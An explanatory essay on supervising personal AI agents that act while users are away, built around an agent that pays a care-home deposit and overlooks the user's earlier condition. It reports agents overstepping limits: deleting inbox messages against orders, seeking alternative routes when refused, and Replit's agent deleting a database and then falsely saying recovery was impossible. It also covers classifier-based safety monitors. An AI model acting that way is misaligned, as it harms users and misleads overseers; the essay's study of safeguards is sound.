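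1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide what she did.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook was ready to guide what he did in the same way.
3. Information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, wherever it is stored.
4. So Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is partly what his belief consists of.

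The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that a person's beliefs can be stored outside the head from the claim that an outside device, such as a calculator, can be part of a person's thinking process. The first is more contentious. Critics such as Adams, Aizawa and Rupert object that a tool can be closely coupled to a mind without being part of it, just as a walker can depend on a stick that isn't part of her leg. Clark and Chalmers could fairly ask what relevant difference there is between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory apart from location. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) notes that the boundary is still in dispute.

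Even if the argument succeeds for Otto, it does not carry over easily to the woman. Clark and Chalmers point to four features of his case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook, can easily reach the information in it, automatically accepts what he finds there, and wrote it down because he had consciously endorsed it.

The agent's choice of home clearly lacks the past endorsement, because during the hike the woman had never heard of this home. If another walker had asked her which home was best, she would have said she did not know. Clark and Chalmers treat such an answer as a sign that stored information is not quite a belief. She had also used the agent only once to choose a care home, and they say they would be much less willing to credit Otto with a belief if he had looked something up once in a guidebook.

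"The Extended Mind" calls it "arguable" whether a person must have consciously endorsed information in the past for it to count as their belief, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. But without this requirement, a woman who always consulted her agent and accepted its answers might acquire a belief about care homes as soon as the agent finished ranking them, before she had seen the result. Her belief would then change whenever the agent revised the ranking. This is a good reason to keep the requirement for judgements that software makes by itself.

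*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically accept what a language model produces, so a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". A careless user might meet the condition of automatic acceptance, but her carelessness would hardly be a reason to treat the agent's conclusions as her own thinking.

If anything in the agent is part of her mind, the best candidate is the condition about her brother. She consciously endorsed it in March, which is why it is in the agent's stored record, but the agent ignored it.

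Other versions of the theory are less strict. Clark and Chalmers allow that a secretary or collaborator could hold some of a person's beliefs, if the person trusts them, relies on them and has access to them enough. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a later version in which a tool can extend the mind to varying degrees, and can complement the brain without copying its functions. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes that an AI system may become part of a user's mind if the two adapt to each other, the system performs an equivalent function, and each affects the other. A personal agent might meet these conditions after years of daily use. But the woman and her agent exchanged no information during the hike, so the agent's work that afternoon is a weak example of integration on any of these views.

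Counting the agent as part of the user's mind would not make its reasons any better, either. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. His notebook is as much a part of his mind as Otto's is of Otto's, but he still walks to the wrong street. Clark has since applied the theory to generative AI, and *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that keep outside tools from degrading a person's own thinking.

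### Is AI output personal?

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers argues that AI-generated content is personal because the user's thinking shapes it. He says an AI model produced more than 95% of the words in the blog post where he argues this. He talked into a microphone for an hour, ran his agents for ten minutes, and spent about two hours reviewing and editing. He describes a conversation with Claude as an example of a "fingerprint" of his thinking. It began with jihad and moved on to Krishna's advice to Arjuna, Lutheran grace, Taoism and *Beowulf*.

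This is quite convincing for the blog post. The 95% counts words, which are mostly the AI's, but most of the ideas presumably came from his dictation. He also spent twice as long reviewing the text as dictating it, so he had a real chance to endorse it.

The conversation is weaker evidence. It may well reveal his interests, but that does not establish whether he or Claude first connected Krishna with Luther, and his memory of that may be unreliable. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) also attributes systematic differences in how readers see writers and their opinions to AI writing help. If readers get a distorted picture of the writer, the text is a poor way to identify the writer's own thinking. Dettmers had less success with email. He still had to check whether an agent's drafts said what he wanted to say, and after more than 100 hours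 building his own system, he was faster with Gmail.

His argument depends on how much the user contributes. The woman contributed one sentence and, in March, a condition that the agent left out. The report about care homes is personal only because it is about her family.

### Does origin matter if she agrees?

A more sensible reply is that it doesn't matter who had the idea, provided she now accepts it. Most people got most of their ideas from parents, teachers and books, and nobody thinks less of a doctor for using a treatment she did not invent. If stable nursing is a good reason to choose a home, it remains one no matter who thought of it.

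This is right if the person has really weighed the idea, but feeling in control is not enough to show that she has. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people about their writing sessions with an opinionated AI assistant while replaying the sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared when people paused, typically for two seconds, and often before they had finished thinking. Writers then spent their effort judging and developing the suggestions. Topics the AI suggested were much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after accounting for text that people had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

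The woman could test her agreement with the report by imagining that it had recommended the runner-up, perhaps for its garden and visiting hours. If she would have found that just as convincing, her agreement is very weak evidence of which home is better.

Where a reason came from can still matter after a person has genuinely endorsed it. Suppose the agent's provider announces a week later that its figures on staff turnover were out of date. If the woman remembers that the point about the nurses came from the agent, she can reconsider it, but if she thinks it was her own observation, she has no reason to connect it with the announcement. Her brother could also be misled if he asks his own agent and it gives the same reason because it runs on the same model. He may think that two people have reached the same conclusion independently, although the reason came from one model both times.

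Who did the thinking may also matter for her father, as it may for Ann with her birthday greeting, and agreeing with the report afterwards does not change that.

### Labelling who contributed what

If people cannot rely on memory, software could keep the record for them. Zindulka and colleagues describe two systems that do this. *HaLLMark* records a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions, and *IdeationWeb* shows the human's and the AI's ideas in different colours on a diagram.

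There is little evidence that such labels help people remember. HaLLMark's designers were concerned with accountability, ownership and outside rules on AI use, not memory. *The AI Memory Gap* measured memory without any aids, so it shows why people might need labels but not whether labels work. A stored history lets people look up who did what, which may be more useful than a better memory, as long as they doubt themselves enough to check.

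Labels could also make people read more critically. In *Human or machine?*, 93.3% of 60 participants said they check a text more carefully when editing if they believe an AI produced it. But this is self-reported, and the failed warnings in the opinion experiments give reason to doubt that people do so.

Each reason in the woman's report could be labeled as coming from something she had said, from a named web page, or from the agent's own weighing of the options. This would help her more than a single "written by AI" label, because she already knows that an AI wrote the report. With separate labels, she might notice that none of the reasons for this home came from her. The software that runs the agent should add these labels from its records wherever it can, because agents often misdescribe their own work.

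Mor Naaman, who worked on the opinion experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that he knows the "seed" of the idea is his. The woman could have done the same before her hike. A note that said "near my brother" would have been useful that evening, and it would have shown her later that the nurses were not on her list.

But a note or label helps only someone who looks at it. Her brother only hears her over the phone, so he won't know that the point about the nurses came from the agent unless she remembers that it did and tells him.

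## Approval points, reports and undo for users who are away

When the woman's brother calls, the agent has already paid the deposit, and she has to explain a decision she may no longer be able to change. Designers have several ways to avoid this. Some apply before the user leaves, some stop the agent while she is out of reach, and others make its work easier to check or reverse when she returns.

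### A plan agreed before departure

In the simplest design, the agent writes down its plan, including how it interprets any vague words, and waits for the user's approval before starting. This addresses what went wrong on the morning of the hike, when the request left out a condition and the agent had to interpret "clearly best" by itself. If the plan had listed the fee, the inspection results and the nursing as its criteria, the woman might have noticed that they didn't include her brother.

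People seem to read the plans that agents propose. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans from the company's programming agent, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action.

A plan cannot settle every choice. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the task lists that coding agents wrote with the plans the same agents gave in their running text. The two agreed only weakly across 535 sessions, with an average score of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task lists usually came early and followed the user's request, while the other plans came after the agent had read the code. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also saw several people change what they wanted once they had seen the options.

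A plan is therefore more useful if it records conditions and limits, because these still apply when the agent has to change its steps. The instruction "Within half an hour of my brother, and pay nothing until I am back" would have worked whichever websites were down that day.

### Checkpoints, free holds and undo windows

A *checkpoint* is a point where the agent must stop until a person or a rule lets it continue. Checkpoints handle choices that the plan did not cover. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common version, in which software sorts each action by how reversible it is and how much damage it could do. The software blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. If it sorts an action wrongly, it can let a dangerous one through or interrupt the user for a harmless one, such as a web search.

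The software that runs an agent's tools has to enforce approval points, because the model may ignore an instruction to wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

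The checkpoint should also cover every way to get the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way when a user refuses permission. An agent that isn't allowed to charge the woman's card might try a bank transfer, so the checkpoint should cover all payments.

A request for approval just before payment can come after the agent has already made choices the user wanted to make. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an agent asked users to confirm sensitive actions such as placing an order, but it frustrated them by choosing among several valid options without consulting them. The information shown at approval may also be out of date. *EnvOS* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on ten tasks in which a fact changed without notice while the agent was working. The agent failed all ten in the ordinary version but passed all ten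 when the review step showed the current facts again before the agent committed.

A user who is out hiking cannot answer an approval request, so the designer also has to decide what the agent should do if nobody replies. For a large payment, the sensible default is not to make the payment and to continue with the rest of the task.

Meanwhile, the agent can often perform a *provisional act*, which has no lasting effect unless the user confirms it. It can leave an email as a draft, or ask the home to hold the room overnight without charge. An act with an *undo window* takes effect unless the user cancels it before the window closes, as when a home refunds deposits for a fortnight. If the user returns late or forgets to respond, a free hold lapses but a deposit becomes final. An undo window is useless if it closes before she returns.

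Provisional acts can be unfair to others. A room on hold for the woman's father is unavailable to other families, so an agent that placed holds at ten homes would protect her by disadvantaging them.

### When the agent should wait

Waiting is also risky, because someone else may take the room. A reasonable rule is for the agent to hold an action if the chance that the user would reject it, multiplied by her loss if it went ahead, exceeds the expected loss from delay.

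Suppose there is a 10% chance that the woman would reject the home and lose the whole deposit. If the agent waits until evening, there is a 20% chance of losing a place worth 500 euros to her.

- Expected loss from paying now: 0.10 × 2,000 = 200 euros
- Expected loss from waiting: 0.20 × 500 = 100 euros

The agent should hold the payment. If cancelling costs only 50 euros, the expected loss from paying falls to 0.10 × 50 = 5 euros, and the agent should pay.

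The rule slightly overstates the cost of waiting, because losing the place costs her nothing if she would have rejected it anyway. If *p* is the chance of rejection, the exact comparison is between an expected loss of 2,000*p* from paying now and 100(1 − *p*) from waiting, or 200 against 90 in the example. Paying a non-refundable deposit is better only when *p* is below about 4.8%, so the agent should do it only if it has very good reason to expect her approval. With the 50-euro cancellation fee, the threshold rises to about 67%. A free hold until evening removes the risk of losing the place, so the agent should always wait if one is available.

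These numbers have to come from different sources. The cost of cancelling is in the home's contract, and the home may say how many other families are interested. Only the woman knows what the place is worth to her, and she would have to tell the agent before leaving. The chance of rejection is the hardest to get because it requires a prediction about her.

Software can make such predictions with some success. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicted what data people would let an agent use, and it was right 94.4% of the time when it was confident. Its accuracy was 66.9% when it had no record of a person's earlier choices. If predictions about deposits were equally good, the confident ones would be wrong 5.6% of the time. This is above the 4.8% threshold, so a non-refundable deposit should still wait for the user.

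The agent's own estimate of the chance of rejection is least reliable when the agent has chosen wrongly, because the same error can cause both mistakes. An agent that has lost the condition about the brother chooses the wrong home and, seeing no reason for the woman to object, might put the chance of rejection at 1%. It then expects a loss of 20 euros and pays. If the true chance is 60%, the expected loss is 1,200 euros. A sub-agent could cause a similar mistake by misreading a non-refundable deposit as one with a 50-euro cancellation fee.

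Waiting too often is the cheaper mistake, since it costs her at most 100 euros in expectation. She would therefore do well to set a fixed limit, such as no non-refundable payment above 200 euros, and let the agent apply the rule only to payments within that limit. The loss should also include what her father would suffer in the wrong home, which the 2,000 euros leave out.

### Approval fatigue

An agent could avoid these estimates by asking about everything, but people then stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*. Constant requests also defeat the purpose of delegating. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, a user who has to approve every command and file change cannot start a large task and walk away.

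Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

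Anthropic also tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. But the stakes for testers were no higher at the start of a session than at the end, so low stakes alone do not easily explain the decline.

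Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. An agent that treated the 97% approval rate as a measure of what the woman wants would put her chance of rejecting the deposit at 3%. It would then calculate an expected loss of 60 euros from paying the deposit and decide to pay it.

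In an experiment reported in *The Buck Stops There* (Stout, Dennis and Wells, 2014), people were more willing to delegate a travel decision to a software agent if it had to get their approval before completing the decision. An approval request that the user barely reads may therefore encourage her to delegate more without protecting her much.

It makes sense to save approval requests for the few acts that merit the user's attention. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent work without asking for approval when he writes code, but goes back to reviewing its actions when the work affects other teams. By that standard, the care home decision needed an approval point, because her father would be the one living there.

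### Rules that users write in advance

Letting users decide once for each type of action is another way to reduce approval requests. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what it was asked to do, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

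| How people gave permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Wrote rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules group blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because 81% of the rules were set to "ask". Participants in that group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The group blocked significantly fewer than the group that reviewed everything, but its difference from the model-assisted group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the comparison.

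Some of the approvals were probably sincere. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to confirm the flight by calling the airport approved it, and many travellers would welcome that call. Yan counted the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it.

A user who is away, such as a hiker, can't answer an agent's requests for approval. The agent can follow "allow" and "never" settings without her, but it should treat "ask" as an instruction to hold the action until she returns.

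### Reports organised by decisions

A report that narrates the agent's steps does not even convey the steps very well. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the agent's report, it could reconstruct about a fifth of the recorded actions. A report can instead list the choices that the agent settled, its grounds for each, and whether the user can still change them. The woman's might begin like this:

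| Decision | Grounds | Can she still change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a deposit of 2,000 euros | Took "reserve" to include a deposit | Until the home's refund deadline |
| Chose this home over the runner-up | Gave most weight to staff turnover | If the runner-up still has a room |
| Set no limit on distance | Found none in the morning's request | Yes, by searching again |
| Discarded homes without an online price list | Wanted to compare fees quickly | Yes, by phoning them |

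She could have noticed the missing condition from the third row, even though the agent did not know about it, but only if the agent had listed its assumptions honestly and thought to include distance.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking 12 people to judge answers from the agent Magentic-UI, using three kinds of summary. When the answer was wrong, people noticed the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks.

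The list of requirements and assumptions worked less well in their redesigned display, which raised people's confidence in wrong answers without making their judgments meaningfully more accurate. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements caused this overconfidence. The check marks were based on the agent's trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly treated as met also got one.

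*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* describes Sidecar, a side panel that lists an agent's decisions as it makes them. In a test with 16 people, the panel helped them notice gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished work. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to interpret its suggestions. Sidecar is meant for people who wait at the screen for a few minutes, so it is uncertain whether the list would help someone who reads it after a day away.

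Better displays may not be enough if nothing signals a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes had a defect that passed every check. People readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. The 50-minute drive was also a silent defect, since the report looked complete and the payment had gone through.

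### A checker separate from the agent

A separate checker can expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Before the payment, a program could take the woman's conditions from her stored notes and the home's address from its website, look up the driving time, and block the deposit. This check needs no language model and doesn't rely on the agent's judgment of its own work.

Anthropic's *auto mode* applies a more general version. An AI classifier examines each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so combining it with human approval would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

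Anthropic gives no rate of false alarms for that test, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. The share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

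In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its apps, not only for programming. The evidence from programming is encouraging for acts such as deleting files, but we can infer little from it about care homes. A checker without information about the brother could classify a payment to a genuine home as safe. Auto mode returns to manual approval if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Any act that then needs the user's approval has to wait if she is away.

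### Undoing a mistake without the agent's help

In July 2025, a programming agent made by Replit deleted investor Jason Lemkin's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, was impossible. *Remediation*, a blog post by Vanlightly based on Lemkin's public account, reports that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

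The backup worked because it did not depend on the agent. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore. Vanlightly also describes how Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder, failed, and continued as though it had succeeded. It moved the user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo this, it could not, because it was wrong about where the files were.

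Vanlightly concludes that an agent may be a poor choice for repairing its own mistakes. He recommends logging each operation before it happens, keeping earlier versions, and making backups that nobody can overwrite. Someone then has to be able to use these logs, versions and backups without the agent.

These methods work better for files than for promises or messages. A user cannot take back an email that someone has already read, and if the runner-up home gave its last room to another family at noon, cancelling the deposit will not recover that room. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission requests show whether a user can recover from an action. The evening report should show this too, and its refund deadline should come from the home's contract because, after the Replit case, it would be unwise to take an agent's word that a payment is final.

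### From permission to challenge

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Hanjing Shi and Dominic DiFranzo follow a single act through seven stages, from permission to a way of challenging it. They examined 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. The table applies their stages to the deposit and shows how many documents clearly described each stage. The permission figure counts documents with clear limits on an agent's authority, and the action figure counts those that clearly described the agent's use of tools.

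| Stage | Question | The woman's deposit | Clear in how many of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what, and until when? | She authorised a reservation, with no limit on the amount | 17 |
| Action | Which step had the consequence? | The payment | 40 |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to that step? | The provider's record, which she may be unable to see | 37 |
| Checkpoint | Where could someone still have stopped it? | Nowhere, once she had left | 6 |
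| Validation | Who checked it independently? | Nobody | 4 |
| Recovery | Who can repair the effect, and by when? | The home, if it accepts a cancellation | 2 |
| Challenge | Who can object and get a review? | Her father has no clear route | 1 |

The stages have to work together on the same act. The checkpoint must come before the payment, and a complete trace of the payment does not make up for a missing checkpoint. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the harder an act is to repair, the stronger the checks it needs beforehand, which agrees with the waiting rule. They do not want seven approval requests for every act, since reading a website may need no checkpoint at all.

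In addition to the few documents that clearly described checkpoints or recovery, 40 described checkpoints partially and 38 described recovery partially, for example by mentioning human review without specifying when it happens. The one document that clearly described a way to challenge an act was a general work on AI design, not an account of a particular agent.

The study covers only what is public. A provider may have a good refund procedure that none of these documents mentions, and researchers writing about tool use have little reason to discuss complaints. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents with plenty of technical detail instead of taking a representative sample, and one person did the coding. The study therefore does not show that only one agent in 63 lets people challenge its acts. Shi and DiFranzo also did not test whether any of the controls work.

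These designs serve the father least. He did not start the agent, he cannot open its trace, and he may not know that software chose the home. Shi and DiFranzo propose that someone in his position should get a notice that identifies the act and the organisation responsible, and explains how to have the act corrected. The home could include this notice in the letter confirming his place, along with the last date for a refund.

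## Agents that point out contradictions with what the user said earlier

One question before the hike might have prevented the problem. Suppose the woman asks that morning for "the best-rated home in the region". The agent quotes what she said in March, that her father must live within half an hour of her brother, and asks whether this still applies. She could answer in a few seconds before she leaves.

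It is hard to tell when an agent should ask the user about a contradiction. A personal agent may store thousands of its user's remarks, many of them out of date, and most requests are unrelated to any of them.

### What counts as a contradiction

Two statements by the same person contradict each other if they cannot both be true, or if no action can satisfy both, at the same time and in the same circumstances. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) gives the example of a speaker who mentions a peanut allergy and later talks about enjoying peanut butter. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026), a paper on agents' memory and privacy, similarly checks invented user profiles for facts that exclude each other and does not count a preference that is merely unusual as a conflict.

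By that standard, the woman's two statements do not contradict each other on their own. They conflict only if the best-rated home is more than half an hour from her brother, which the agent can check only by looking up the ratings and driving times. If 15 of the 60 homes are close enough and ratings are unrelated to distance, there is a three in four chance that the best-rated home is too far away.

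She may also have meant the best-rated home among those that meet her conditions, and a human assistant who knew the family would probably take it that way. But "in the region" could mean that she has decided to look further afield. Several other situations resemble a contradiction and call for a different response:

| Relation to the March condition | Example | Does the condition still apply? |
|---|---|---|
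| Contradiction | She wants the best-rated home, which is 50 minutes away, and has not dropped the condition | Unclear until she chooses |
| Change of mind | "The distance doesn't matter any more" | No |
| Conditional preference | In March she added "as long as he does the visiting", and he has since moved abroad | No, because he no longer visits |
| Exception | "For the two weeks after Dad's operation, anywhere will do" | Yes, but not for this stay |
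| Conflict with a fact | No home within half an hour has a free room | Yes, but no home can meet it |

A contradiction and a change of mind can look identical in an agent's records, because both consist of an old statement and a newer one that does not fit it. *EvoMemState* (2026) describes a memory system for personal agents that labels the two differently. A newer preference "supersedes" an older one of the same kind, while an unresolved clash is labeled "conflicts with". The system keeps both statements in either case.

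Applying the labels is harder than defining them. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) presents ARIEL, a system that uses people's past decisions to judge whether they would share a piece of data. Those decisions sometimes contradict each other, and the paper recommends asking the person when this happens. But when ARIEL makes a wrong judgement, it is hard to tell whether the system reasoned badly or the person had been inconsistent. ARIEL also cannot detect by itself that someone has grown more cautious with age, so the paper suggests periodically asking users whether the agent's decisions still suit them.

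### A procedure for checking a request

An agent could check the woman's request in six steps:

1. **Store her statements.** The agent saves her exact words, the date, the message they came from, and any limits she put on them.
2. **Search for the relevant ones.** It looks for statements that bear on the new request, including those that share no words with it. "Best-rated home in the region" does not mention her brother.
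3. **Compare.** It checks whether any available home satisfies both the request and the earlier statement.
4. **Classify.** If none does, it works out whether she has changed her mind, made an exception, or set a condition that no longer holds. If none of these fits, it treats the clash as a contradiction.
5. **Respond.** It asks her if she is there, holds any action that would be hard to undo, or goes ahead and notes the conflict in its report if little is at stake.
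6. **Record her answer.** It saves the new statement with its date and marks whether it replaces the old one or is an exception to it.

The agent should go through steps 2 to 4 when she makes the request and again just before it commits to a home. Only the second check can reveal that the best-rated home is 50 minutes away.

Some evidence suggests that the second check would help. Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, tested 17 freely downloadable models as booking agents. Each had a dated record of a simulated user's preferences and an instruction to take the cheapest option that met the user's requirements. Adding an outdated entry that contradicted a newer one raised the share of bookings that broke the current requirement only from 19% to 21%. The models could mostly tell which entry was newer when the record contained both.

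The agents often failed to apply a requirement even when nothing contradicted it. In 14% of these cases, they booked the cheapest option although the record ruled it out. In another 11%, they booked a more expensive option with the highest rating, as an agent choosing a care home might. When the simulated user repeated the requirement after the agent's first step, bookings of the cheapest, unsuitable option fell from 14.4% to 4.2%, but bookings of the top-rated option did not fall. Software could give the same reminder by repeating the relevant statement before a payment.

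Agents also don't reliably ask the user when they should. In some tests, the record showed that the user was undecided and wanted the agent to ask before booking, but the agents asked only 46% of the time. Software therefore needs to enforce important questions as it would any other checkpoint.

### If the user is out of reach

The easiest solution is for the agent to ask the user, before she leaves, which of the two statements should take priority if they turn out to conflict.

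If the agent finds the conflict while she is walking, it can still do most of its work. It can find the best-rated home in the region and the best-rated home within half an hour of her brother, and ask both for a free hold instead of paying a deposit. Its evening report to her can then open with her two statements, their dates, and the best home that fits each one.

If the agent has to choose one reading in the meantime, applying the March condition is safer. If that turns out to be wrong, she can widen the search that evening, having lost a day and perhaps a room. If the agent wrongly ignores the condition, she may lose 2,000 euros and her father may lose visits.

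### Searching for reasons not to comply

The second step of the procedure requires an agent to find a few relevant remarks among thousands. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) tests this with 185 invented profiles, each with an average of 2,035 stored facts about a person's health, plans, possessions, friends and surroundings. The test's 3,249 requests look harmless by themselves, but 1,641 of them conflict with the stored facts. On average, about four facts are relevant to each request. In one example, a user wants to take a friend to a seafood restaurant, but the stored facts include the friend's shellfish allergy.

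An ordinary search for facts that resemble the request would tend to find other restaurants instead of the allergy. PACEMAKER, the system that Kim and colleagues propose, also searches for reasons to refuse:

1. A model reads the request and the date, and lists up to three ways in which the request might conflict with the user's circumstances.
2. It writes up to three *counter-queries*, which are searches for facts that would create such a conflict. The original request serves as one more search.
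3. The program runs each search by matching words and again by similarity of meaning, and takes the top ten facts each time.
4. It merges the lists. A fact at rank *r* in a list gains *w*/(60 + *r*) points, where *w* is 1.2 for a counter-query and 1.0 for the original request.
5. A model picks the ten most useful facts. The program follows links from these to similar facts, for up to five steps, and a model again picks ten.
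6. A model uses those ten facts to decide whether to carry out the request, and explains why.

The two weights strongly favour the counter-queries, even though they look almost equal. The tenth result of a counter-query gains 1.2/70 ≈ 0.0171 points, more than the 1/61 ≈ 0.0164 points for the first result of the original request. In the care home case, a counter-query about who will visit the father could find the sentence about the brother.

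The table shows how often each of three small models made the right decision for the right main reason. The first figure in each cell is for requests with a conflict and the second for requests without one.

| What the model received | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant facts | 79% / 94% | 77% / 98% | 93% / 90% |
| All the stored facts | 31% / 85% | 56% / 91% | 72% / 74% |
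| Results of a word search | 42% / 84% | 40% / 91% | 57% / 78% |
| Results of a search by meaning | 38% / 88% | 34% / 92% | 50% / 78% |
| Results from PACEMAKER | 53% / 85% | 59% / 92% | 76% / 79% |

PACEMAKER handled conflicts better than the other realistic methods, beating the next best by 3 to 11 percentage points, but it usually worked from incomplete evidence. With GPT-5.4-mini, its final ten facts included at least one relevant fact for 83% of requests, but every relevant fact for only 13%. Search is also only part of the problem. Even when GPT-5.4-mini received only the relevant facts, it got 23% of the conflicts wrong, or right for the wrong reason. Larger models might well do better.

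GPT-5.4-mini wrote the profiles, facts and requests and also graded the answers, although human reviewers agreed with 93.5% of the grades they checked. Most of the conflicting requests (980 of 1,641) clash with a schedule or an outside condition such as roadworks, not with anything the user said earlier. The other 661 involve personal constraints, often someone else's, like the friend's allergy.

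The instructions for generating requests even excluded users who knowingly ask for something that breaks their own firm limits, because this would be implausible. The filter was not perfect, since one published example is a man who avoids loud nightlife but asks for a nightclub table near the speakers. But people do forget their own conditions, or leave them out when they are in a hurry. The results therefore show how well a system finds relevant facts, but are weaker evidence of how well it would handle the woman's request.

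*Claw-Anything* (2026) tests agents on 200 tasks in simulated digital lives. Each task includes months of activity and, on average, about 190,000 words of records. The tasks contain clashing appointments, budget limits and contradictory information. In one type of task, the calendar looks normal, but a chat message reveals a problem that the agent will find only if it checks the chat. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 34.5% of tasks on a single attempt. Success rates fell markedly as the number of conflicts in a task rose.

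Agents succeeded in 6.7% of tasks that required them to offer help without a request, compared with 25.9% of the others. This suggests they would be poor at giving reminders, because a user who has forgotten a condition she set will not ask about it. The most common failure was finding the relevant information but not acting on it properly. Claude Opus 4.7 more often failed by asking for too much clarification. Newer models have appeared since, so the success rates are probably out of date.

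### Most warnings can be false

If real contradictions are rare, it is hard for an agent to avoid questioning the user too often. Suppose a user makes 200 requests and 10 of them contradict something she said earlier. If the agent catches 80% of the real contradictions and wrongly flags 10% of the other requests, it will flag 8 real contradictions and 19 requests that contradict nothing.

- Real conflicts flagged: 0.80 × 10 = 8
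- False alarms: 0.10 × 190 = 19
- Share of alarms that are real: 8 / 27 ≈ 30%

So the user gets 27 warnings, of which 19 are mistaken, and the checker still misses two conflicts. In general, if a share *b* of requests contain a conflict, and the checker catches a share *s* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is:

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise the share of warnings that identify real conflicts to 46%, while catching all ten conflicts would raise it only to 34%. A designer who wants people to take the warnings seriously should therefore reduce false alarms first.

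The same calculation works with PACEMAKER's error rates, counting only whether it made the right decision:

| Checker | Real conflicts flagged, of 10 | False alarms, of 190 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 8.0 | 19.0 | 30% |
| PACEMAKER with Qwen3-4B | 6.1 | 15.0 | 29% |
| PACEMAKER with GPT-5.4-mini | 6.5 | 6.1 | 51% |
| PACEMAKER with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.2 | 26.8 | 23% |

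These figures are only illustrative. About half of the requests in the test contained a conflict, and nobody knows how common conflicts are in ordinary use or whether the error rates would be the same there.

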